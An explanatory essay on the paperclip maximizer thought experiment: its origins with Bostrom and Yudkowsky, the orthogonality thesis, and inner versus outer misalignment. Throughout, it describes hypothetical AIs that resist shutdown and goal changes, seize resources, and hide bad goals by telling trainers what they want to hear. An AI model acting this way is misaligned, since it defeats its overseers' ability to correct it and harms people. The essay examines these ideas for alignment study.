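# The paperclip maximizer: what the thought experiment assumes about goals, values and pluralism

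## The original texts and the terms they use

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. In it, a machine far more capable than any human has one aim, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine gathers resources because it can make more paperclips with them, and it stops people from switching it off because it would then make none. Eventually it kills everyone, turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, and starts on the rest of space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, did much to spread the example. In his version, as quoted by the economist Caplan (2016), the machine "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms", and every person it leaves alive is material it could have used for paperclips.

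The choice of paperclips is deliberate. According to the wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the example works because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips don't stir strong feelings, as curing cancer or winning a war would. Forum members call the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

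### Two passages in one paper

The text most people cite is only a few pages long. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) surveys the unusual ethical issues that building a superintelligence would raise. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. IBM's Deep Blue does not qualify because it can only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community achieve things no individual could, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. A person cannot, for example, hold a conversation with the scientific community as a whole.

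Bostrom mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. The seventh item is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, and he gives two examples. One is a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to serve humanity, or a particular human, and which has no wish to rebel. The other has a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Both examples matter equally here, because it reads human psychology into a clever machine to assume either that it must resent servitude or that it must come to care about what people care about. The passage does not mention a programmer, an instruction or human extinction, and Bostrom does not ask how the machine got its goal.

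The second passage comes three sections later, where Bostrom asks whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. One risk he lists is a failure to give the machine a philanthropic goal. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only a select group, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. Returning to his earlier example, he says such a mistake could produce a machine that converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. A subtler outcome is a false utopia that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. He concludes that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

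Bostrom uses paperclips in one passage to show how wide the range of possible motives is, and in another to show what harm a design error might cause. A reader can accept the first point and still doubt the second, for instance by thinking that a paperclip-maximizing mind could exist but that no competent team would build one by accident. It is harder to accept the second and doubt the first, because an error could produce such a mind only if one were possible. Later readers have tended to discuss only one of the passages.

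Retellings have also added a factory owner and an order for paperclips, neither of which appears in Bostrom's paper. He does not say what the well-meaning programmers were trying to build. They may have asked for paperclips without setting a limit, or they may have wanted something else altogether. The remark about wishes somewhat supports the first reading, but it comes straight after the false utopia and may concern only that. Earlier in the paper, moreover, Bostrom suggests that people could use the superintelligence itself to work out what they really meant by a request, which would lower the risk from clumsy wording.

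Bostrom ends the paper by recommending that superintelligence be built "with great care, as soon as possible". He argues that it could help people survive other dangers, above all weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and that if the nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both risks in turn.

### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in public on 11 March 2003, some months before Bostrom's paper appeared. He was writing on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology argued about nanotechnology, freezing the dead, morality and AI. His subject was a class of hostile AIs, and it disturbed him that, of the qualities under discussion, they would have only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Nobody has found an earlier public mention.

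That does not settle who had the idea. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July 2003, and the text appeared on his website around the start of August. Because scholars submit conference papers months ahead, he probably wrote it in the first half of 2003 or even late in 2002, possibly before Yudkowsky's post. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without explanation, as if the example were already familiar or too simple to need one. Each man knew the other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. One may have picked up the example from the other in conversation, or both may have thought of it separately.

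Yudkowsky believes he came up with the paperclip maximizer first. He said so on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his, probably on the Extropians list or on SL4, which he founded. No such message has been found.

Much of this dating relies on a search of the archives that a LessWrong user ran with the AI model Claude. The search dated the first talk of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing there about "a mind that only wants paperclips" on 15 February of that year. This error doesn't affect the date of the March 2003 post, which the Extropians archive records, but it weakens the claim that nothing came before that post. There is also a lot to search. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post that introduces a browsable copy of the archive, counts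 about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 writers over roughly eight years. Subscribers had also agreed to keep the list's early discussions private.

Older versions of the LessWrong entry named Bostrom as the first to describe the paperclip maximizer. A later version traced it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and a still later one to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Outside the forum, Bostrom's paper had the advantage of being in print. A philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006, and Susan Schneider included it in her 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

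The two could dispute only the origin of the image, because the worry behind it is older. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines required to serve people and guard them from harm end up running every part of human life and lobotomizing those who object. In 1970, the statistician I. J. Good sketched a superintelligent machine pursuing a pointless goal.

### Agents, goals and utility functions

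In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella is an agent, and so, in a limited sense, is a chess program that compares moves by the positions they lead to. An agent need not be conscious or have feelings. Saying that the paperclip maximizer "wants" paperclips need only mean that it picks whichever action it expects to produce the most of them.

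The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* distinguishes final goals, which an agent values as ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values only as means to its final goals. For example, a commuter usually catches the train to get to work, and works to pay the rent. These instrumental goals ultimately serve something the commuter wants for its own sake, perhaps the company of the people they live with. Bostrom uses both "top goal" and "supergoal" to mean a final goal that stands above all the agent's others.

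For people, paperclips are instrumental. They hold paper together, and an office that stops using paper stops buying them. In February 2004, Keith Henson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that a paperclip-making machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and eventually give up on sticking papers together and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky asked in reply what any of that would matter so long as there were paperclips. Henson's machine makes paperclips to serve a further purpose, so it can discover that something else serves that purpose better. Yudkowsky had written earlier in the same discussion that "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated", and his machine has no purpose beyond paperclips. Whatever it learns about metallurgy or offices will change its methods but not its goal.

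A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, someone choosing a flat might add points for quiet and subtract points for each hundred pounds of rent. If they could score every possible flat this way, the scores would be a utility function for flats, and the best choice would be the flat with the highest score. When the results of an action are uncertain, the agent multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds these up. Economists call this total the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

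The paperclip maximizer has an unusually simple rule. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines its utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. If clip 1 lasts *t*₁ seconds, clip 2 lasts *t*₂ seconds and so on, then, up to a choice of units,

*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …

The maximizer might face a choice between two plans. Plan A is certain to yield 100 paperclips that last a year each, or 100 clip-years. Plan B has an even chance of yielding 300 such paperclips or none, which averages 150 clip-years. A person who needs 100 paperclips for the office would choose A, but the maximizer chooses B because, under its rule, each additional paperclip is worth as much as the first, however many it already has.

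The formula also has no term for people, who affect the score only by changing how many paperclips there are and how long they last. A future with eight billion humans scores the same as a future with none if the paperclips are the same, and lower if the empty future has one more paperclip of the same durability.

Yudkowsky allows that the agent may be "bounded", meaning that it can examine only some of its possible actions and can only estimate their consequences. He requires only that, of two actions it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

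### Three meanings of pluralism

People who find the scenario too simple often say that real minds, or the real world, are more plural. They may mean any of three things.

They may mean that one agent can have many goals. A person wants rest, work, friends and a good reputation, and trades one off against another. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that humans have so many competing drives, plans and ideals that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and a person may not have one. By contrast, he thought a superintelligence might be built with one clear top goal, and he wanted it to be. Such an agent has a reason to keep its goal, since changing it would make the goal less likely to be met. He hoped this would keep a friendly machine friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal of making paperclips.

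They may mean that there can be many agents, such as several AIs, or AIs alongside governments and companies, each able to get in the others' way. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, but also that copying a software mind costs almost nothing, so a great many could soon exist. Many agents may still share one goal. Yudkowsky and Henson argued partly about a mind spread across galaxies, and Yudkowsky saw no conflict between parts that all wanted everything to become paperclips. Henson answered that distant minds would at least have different information, so two of them, each steering a galaxy away from a collision, might dodge the same way, like people who meet on a pavement. Yudkowsky proposed that both plan their joint moves using only the facts that both could see.

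Or they may mean that human beings have many conceptions of the good. A monk and a property developer can agree on every fact about a valley and still disagree about what would be best to do with it. Bostrom's paper comes close to this question but doesn't quite address it. He argues that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide, and he leaves open how to divide it. Dividing the benefits wouldn't settle what counts as a benefit, since the monk and the developer could each receive half the valley and still disagree about what valleys should be used for.

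These kinds of plurality can vary independently. A single AI with no rivals may have a hundred goals, ten rival AIs may have one simple goal each, and in either case the people living alongside them may agree on very little.

### What people take the story to mean

Some readers take the story as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal, with paperclips standing in for that goal. Others take it as a warning about instructions, in which somebody asks for paperclips and the machine carries the request too far. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine that ended up with an arbitrary goal when its makers had aimed for another, and LessWrong's entry is now called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Other readers think the story implies that intelligence itself is a moral defect, so that a cleverer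 machine is a worse one. Still others see a war between two sides. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's own narrative as a "battle of the utility functions". He thinks it is easy to simplify this into a "battle of the preferred-patterns", in which the AIs want to fill the universe with paperclips and the humans want to fill it with fun.

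## The scenario as a claim about which minds are possible

Readers who take the story as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis claim only that a machine could want paperclips and be extremely good at getting what it wants. Their claim doesn't depend on the factories, the extinction or the programmers' mistake. This is the most modest reading of the scenario and the easiest to defend.

### Bostrom's thesis

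Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, nine years after his first paper on the subject. He describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem like opposites because we compare people with other people, but their brains would be nearly identical. Because human minds are the ones we know, we tend to expect other minds to have human wants even when there is no reason to. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive, without asking why it would.

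An alien would have evolved, so one might guess that it cares about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of these. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi forever, or to make paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles, where each point stands for a possible agent.

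He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible but hard to build. Elsewhere in the paper he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human values. The thesis doesn't depend on that guess about engineering.

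### The argument in steps

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Many people use the word more broadly, to include good judgement about what is worth doing. If intelligence includes wanting the right things, the orthogonality thesis is false by definition, but then the word no longer helps anyone predict what a powerful machine would do.

Given the narrower meaning, "which of these actions would lead to the most paperclips?" has a factual answer. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry that the AI Alignment Forum now hosts and credits to Yudkowsky and other editors, makes the point with a story about aliens. Suppose they credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would also remember to grow food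 and eat it, because we would make fewer paperclips if we were starving.

The last step is that a system could find the answer and act on it without payment. The aliens' money explains why humans would do this, but it isn't needed to work out which plan yields the most paperclips. Replacing only the paperclip maximizer's utility function gives a description of an agent with a different goal.

For example, a planner with a tonne of steel wire could make roughly a million paperclips or the spokes for about two thousand bicycles. It needs to understand steel, machines and wheels to work this out, and then it has to rank the two results. A planner that wants paperclips and a planner that wants people to have bicycles can use the same forecasts, and a mistake about the strength of steel would hurt them both.

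Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, because a mind can work out how to pursue that goal. In the strong form, this agent need not be any more complicated, inefficient or defective than the goal itself requires. If a paperclip maximizer could exist only with a fault that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, the weak form would still be true but the strong form would be false. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need that fault, so it could outthink one that made them for their own sake.

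Some goals are impossible for any agent. We could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much we were paid. For other goals, the orthogonality thesis requires only that some agent design could pursue them, not that every design could. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical learning agent, can only have goals about its sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, and its designers could not easily give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world.

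Arbital's editors also say it would count against their thesis if a mind found it especially hard to keep pursuing any goal other than kindness to all thinking beings. They don't treat that difficulty as part of the goal, which would make the thesis true by definition. They answer, much as Bostrom did in 2003, that a paperclip maximizer would want to keep its goal.

### Strange goals and false beliefs

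One popular argument for the thesis is weaker than it looks. If minds can differ in a million yes-or-no details, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be wrong. But the same reasoning would imply that some possible superintelligence believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital's editors raise this problem. A commenter on the entry compared the argument to concluding that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, when in fact none does.

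A better argument is that false beliefs make a mind worse at achieving its goals, but preferring paperclips to people does not. For example, a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of wire. A paperclip maximizer would also have a reason to study science, even with no curiosity about anything except paperclips. If we can see that electromagnetism would help with making paperclips, a very intelligent maximizer could see it too, and would study the subject for that reason.

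Another of the commenter's examples was a mind with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some defenders of the thesis exclude such preferences because they do not count them as goals. The commenter replied that there might be further exclusions nobody has discovered, and that it would be more useful to find out which goals a powerful mind can have than to insist that it can have nearly any. A defender answered that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would both still be possible if circular preferences were excluded. That is enough for this reading of the scenario, but it does little to show which other goals are possible.

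Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more technical criticism of the strong form. In the comments on the entry, he objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. He imagined a powerful mind with many internal processes, some of them good at spreading themselves at the expense of the whole. Keeping these in check for the sake of a fixed goal might take constant effort, which a mind could avoid by letting its character drift. He also suggested that a complicated goal might take slightly more work to pursue than a simple one, because information about the goal has to reach every part of the mind that acts on it.

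He did not think a small handicap would matter much. In his rough model, two projects compete to take over the world, and each project's productivity varies at random by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. He called the loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He also thought that if the thesis failed for some goals, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips. If he is right, disproving the strong form might be a reason to worry more.

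### Hume on reason and desire

The idea that reason does not choose our ends is much older than computers. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A person with that preference would be monstrous, but the preference alone would not make them wrong about what destroys worlds or scratches fingers. Hume also complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. For example, the fact that it is sunny does not imply that someone should go outside unless it is combined with something else, such as their wish for fresh air.

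Many philosophers follow Hume in holding that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If that is right, a machine could learn every fact and still want only paperclips. Bostrom argues that this theory supports his view but that his view doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even be so unlike us that it had nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

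Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers expect a rational person to have reasonable preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would, but he keeps making the same choice. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be excellent at planning, for example when scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

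### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). When he posted a draft on LessWrong, he said he was writing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would consider the paper a success if people with that instinct had to argue for it instead of assuming it.

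Armstrong first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient can't remain highly intelligent. An agent also can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, and defends the thesis for the rest.

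Armstrong then sets out what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to believe. There must be some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. A human society that badly wanted to design such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and no training method or course of evolution could produce one either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for paperclips they do seem hard to believe.

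For AIs of about human ability, Armstrong argues from the variety of people. Human beings have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he thinks that if we could build an AI at all, we could give it any goal a person has ever had. He suggests that we could extend the range further by copying the mind of a charity worker devoted to saving distant strangers and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He concedes that this is speculative.

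Another of his examples is a person with a gun to their head, who will put great effort and ingenuity into almost any task the gunman names, though the gun has not changed how intelligent they are. Armstrong suggests building an AI with a simple part that measures progress on the task and punishes failure, and an intelligent part that does the work to avoid punishment. This is good evidence that the same skill can serve almost any end, but weaker evidence that the task could be the machine's final goal. The intelligent part's only goal is still to avoid punishment, and it would disable the simple part if it could.

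Ordinary life has milder examples. Speedrunners spend years learning to finish a video game a few seconds faster. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of computers that race to find a number that gives a small enough result when put through a scrambling formula. The number has no other use, but the race has led people to design special chips and look all over the world for cheap electricity. People can put a great deal of skill into reaching a pointless target. But they do it for money, fun or a reputation, so these cases don't show a mind that wants the target for its own sake.

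Armstrong's best argument that a superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. Before each decision, the second AI asks the oracle what every available action would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. A critic could say that no such oracle is possible, perhaps because any superintelligence would have its own aims and refuse to help. Armstrong replies that every superintelligence must predict the results of its actions in order to choose among them. The critic would have to explain why this ability works for some goals and not for others.

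He argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines that people could build, though he does not claim to have proved the thesis for them. His only conclusion for AI designers is a warning that intelligence alone will not give a machine good goals, so they will have to build them in carefully.

### Describing a mind without endorsing it

The thesis is a descriptive claim about what could exist, and it implies no normative claim about what is good. An epidemiologist can predict that measles will spread through an unvaccinated school without wanting it to. Similarly, someone can predict that an agent will convert a car factory to making paperclips without claiming that paperclips are worth more than cars, or that all goals are equally good.

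On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximizer dismantles a person because it has correctly worked out that doing so leads to more paperclips. It never considers what anything is worth, so it does not disagree with us about the value of human life. We would learn nothing about right and wrong by watching it, because it was never trying to work out what is right.

People easily confuse the two kinds of claim when they use the word "stupid". If a man spends forty years building a perfect cathedral out of matchsticks, a neighbour may admire every joint and still call it a stupid way to spend a life. The neighbour is judging the aim, not the skill, and people who call a paperclip maximizer stupid are usually doing the same. In his March 2003 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky observed that the goal seems so stupid to us only because we bring our whole moral outlook to it. A mind could lack that outlook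 without lacking any knowledge of how to make paperclips.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly objects to calling the machine a psychopath. The word suggests a departure from the human norm, and he argues that human norms never applied to a paperclip maximizer. He wouldn't call a nuclear weapon a psychopath either, though he agrees that either could be terrible.

Some philosophers define intelligence so that an agent with absurd ends does not count as intelligent. They can use the word that way, but a machine that can surround a star with solar collectors can do so whether or not we call it intelligent.

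### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis gives no probability that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer. It applies equally to kind machines, and Arbital's editors want it partly to show that a nice AI is possible. Caplan, who was disputing Yudkowsky's case for AI danger, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The case for danger needs a further argument about how people make AIs. In *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present as a separate claim their view that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals".

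*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of switching between claims. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible. At other times they write as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so that a friendly AI would be a lucky accident. The thesis's name makes the claims easier to confuse, because "orthogonal" sounds like a statistical term for "uncorrelated".

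The accusation is fair wherever someone does this, because possibility and correlation are different. Muggsy Bogues played fourteen seasons in the NBA at five feet three inches tall, but professional basketball players are still much taller than other people on average. Similarly, every pairing of intelligence and goals might be possible while the minds that people actually build show a strong pattern. That pattern could be reassuring, if the methods that make machines capable also tend to give them decent aims, or it could be alarming.

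*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues for one such pattern. It grants that strange minds are logically possible, but holds that in a competitive world, agents that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world should outlast agents that value something arbitrary. If so, paperclip maximizers could be rare but would still be possible, so the argument does not contradict the thesis as Arbital's editors state it. The argument predicts minds devoted to becoming more intelligent, but gives no assurance that they would be kind or that humans could live alongside them.

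The thesis also leaves open whether there are moral facts. Bostrom thinks that even if there are, and even if anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to understand them that way. *The Domain of Orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that such moral facts would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals.

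Bostrom had long distinguished recognizing what is good from being moved by it. In a December 1998 mailing-list exchange, he accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but thought it a separate question whether it would act accordingly. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Yudkowsky, later one of the thesis's best-known defenders, replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". In 2003, Bostrom again allowed that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, but still left its designers to decide what it would want.

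### Whether the story is only about us

A different kind of critic doubts that imaginary machines can teach us anything about real ones. Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas magazine, 2026) opens with the charge that thought experiments like Bostrom's "tell us less about artificial intelligence than about our own intuitions and fears".

Larson places the paperclip maximizer in a long line of thought experiments. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing against other parts and nothing that explained a perception. Einstein, at sixteen, imagined keeping pace with a light beam and asked what he would see. Newton saw an apple fall and asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon.

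These examples depend on intuition to different degrees. Newton and Einstein later produced theories that other people could check against astronomical observations. Leibniz's mill depends much more on what the visitor already believes, because someone who thinks perception is just a certain arrangement of moving parts could take the same tour and remain unconvinced. Larson's charge is strongest against thought experiments like the mill.

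As a claim about possible minds, the paperclip maximizer works like a counterexample. If someone asserts that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have decent goals, a defender of the thought experiment can describe a machine that would not and ask which part of it could not exist. The argument doesn't depend on anyone fearing the machine, and one that counted sand on Boracay would serve equally well. A critic can still attack the description, as Christiano did when he asked whether holding a goal fixed might have a drawback. But his question was about how minds work, and people's fear of the machine is not evidence for either side.

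The charge does count against anyone who uses the story as a forecast, because imagining a scenario vividly is no evidence that it will happen. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tales in which AIs develop a will to survive, seize resources and manipulate people. It holds that these tales "say more about us than they do about language models", the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Whether or not that is right about language models, they are only one kind of possible AI, and the thesis is about all possible AIs.

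Bostrom might accept part of Larson's charge, because the thought experiment was about our intuitions from the start. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), he created it to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, which they tend to imagine as an especially clever maths nerd. One of those intuitions is that a machine clever enough to remake the world would also be wise enough not to fill it with paperclips.

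## The scenario as a warning about instructions carried too far

In the best-known version of the story, a factory owner installs a very capable AI and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. The AI fills the first boxes, then buys up the region's steel, and eventually takes apart the delivery vans, the town and the owner. It does what the owner asked throughout, but the owner hadn't thought the request through.

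Reviewing a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for *The Spectator*, Steven Poole says the problem is simply that you tell the AI to make paperclips but don't tell it when to stop. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun calls the story a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence". The headline of IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing…* (2026) also implies that somebody designed the AI for the job.

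Bostrom's own writing supports this reading better than its critics sometimes allow. In his 2003 paper, the paperclip factories result from a mistake by well-meaning programmers, and the warning about wishes comes two sentences later. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI manages production at a factory, a detail the paper lacked. Someone has deliberately given it the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips, and it turns the Earth and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips, a phrase that Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes.

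Other writers make the same point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that his food did too. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from *God AI* by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, summarizes the problem as a poorly thought out prompt, or typed instruction, that leads an advanced AI to do something disastrous.

In Ovid's version, Midas repents, and the god who granted his wish lets him wash it off in a river. The owner of the paperclip factory may not be able to undo the order, because the AI would resist any change to its goal. A Church Times feature quotes an illustration by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent then destroys the books it had wanted to protect. To the AI, an owner who came back to change the order would be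 much like the arsonist.

The lesson about careless wishes is real, because everyday instructions leave out most of what the speaker means. A manager who tells her staff to get the orders out by Friday, whatever it takes, does not mean that they may steal a lorry. Her staff know this and would not want to steal one anyway, but an AI might know what she meant and not care.

### Understanding the order is not enough

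Rhizome's essay asks how likely it is that an AI clever enough to take over the world would remain unable to interpret its creators' intentions. This is a good objection to any retelling in which the AI misunderstands its instructions, and it is stronger now that chatbots can usually work out what people mean from quite sloppy requests.

On the popular reading, though, the AI doesn't have to misunderstand its owner. Suppose its utility function counts paperclips, and the owner wanted only enough to fill one lorry. The AI can know what the owner wanted, and may even use that knowledge, for instance to predict when the owner will start to worry. But the owner's wishes aren't part of the utility function, so knowing them gives the AI no reason to stop.

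The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) writes in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, since its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

So the owner needs an AI that wants what the order was for, and a more carefully worded order might not produce one.

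### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky thinks the factory story misses his point. In 2018 he contrasted his intended meaning with the one that had spread. He had meant that handing the future to just any superintelligence would be dangerous, because the outcome that best satisfies its utility function may seem nearly worthless to us, even if we were very open to strange forms of life. In the version that spread, the first human-level AI appears in a paperclip factory and mechanically follows its orders, doing what the humans had in mind but too much of it. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2022.

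He has also described how such a machine might come about, and in his account nobody orders it to make paperclips. A research team trains an AI to do something sensible, perhaps obey human orders safely. The team cannot read its preferences, which are spread across several neural networks. When the AI misbehaves, the programmers patch the fault, but some bad strategies survive in parts of the system that are harder to inspect. Eventually the AI seems to behave well, because it has become good enough at predicting what people want to hear. The programmers find and remove six bad goals but miss a seventh. When somebody suggests slowing down, somebody else points out that China and Russia have stolen an earlier copy of the code.

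The goal that survives might descend from a reward signal, the score that marked good behaviour during training. Researchers have begun to test whether training makes current models seek such scores. By the time the AI is powerful, the goal has changed so much that some tiny molecular structure satisfies it best, and the AI fills space with copies of that structure. It might look a little like a paperclip, though Yudkowsky's defenders agree that this shape is very improbable. The paperclip stands for whatever the process happens to produce.

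AI researchers call this inner misalignment, in which training aims at one goal and the AI comes to have another. In outer misalignment, the designers specify the wrong goal and the AI pursues it. A better order from the factory owner might have saved everyone if the AI was outer-misaligned, but an inner-misaligned AI would still have made its shapes once it was free to, whatever the owner had asked for.

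LessWrong's entry adopted this account. Its editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", changed its paperclips to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", and added a note that the original lesson had concerned inner misalignment. The new name makes the factory harder to imagine, since people might plausibly order paperclips but not molecular squiggles. The revision history shows that the note first stated the original lesson as fact, and that a later edit attributed it to Yudkowsky.

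That edit was sensible. Yudkowsky's mailing-list post of March 2003 mentions minds devoted to making paperclips but doesn't describe how they came to want them. His 2018 statement is about where a goal leads, and it would be just as true of a goal someone had typed in by mistake. The story about training comes from his other account. He is the best authority on what he meant, but not on what Bostrom meant, and a reader who learned the example from *Superintelligence* and pictures a factory has not misread it.

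Repetition also contributed to the misunderstanding. If writers had used a new example each time, readers could have noticed what the examples had in common and ignored the rest. Instead, they kept hearing about paperclips, an ordinary product that somebody might well order.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, discusses how likely training is to produce a goal nobody wanted in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he compares training to human evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and sex, and who went on to invent diet drinks and contraception. The comparison is imperfect because no engineer was watching evolution and correcting it. But engineers can correct only the flaws they can see, which is why the programmers in Yudkowsky's account fail.

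It is also unclear how arbitrary an AI's goals would be. The order of children's lessons at primary school has little effect on whether they come to love their families, but what they study at university may strongly affect which party they later campaign for, or whether they work in a homeless shelter. If an AI's goals form the way family love does, researchers might be able to predict and steer them, but if they form more like a choice of career, small accidents of training could matter a great deal.

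### Three failures and their remedies

In ordinary reporting, "misalignment" covers all of this. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions the paperclip factories alongside engineered diseases and nuclear war. It describes misalignment as AI models acting without authorization, coordinating with other models or evading oversight, and adds that this would not come from malice. This describes the behaviour but not its cause, which determines what remedy would work.

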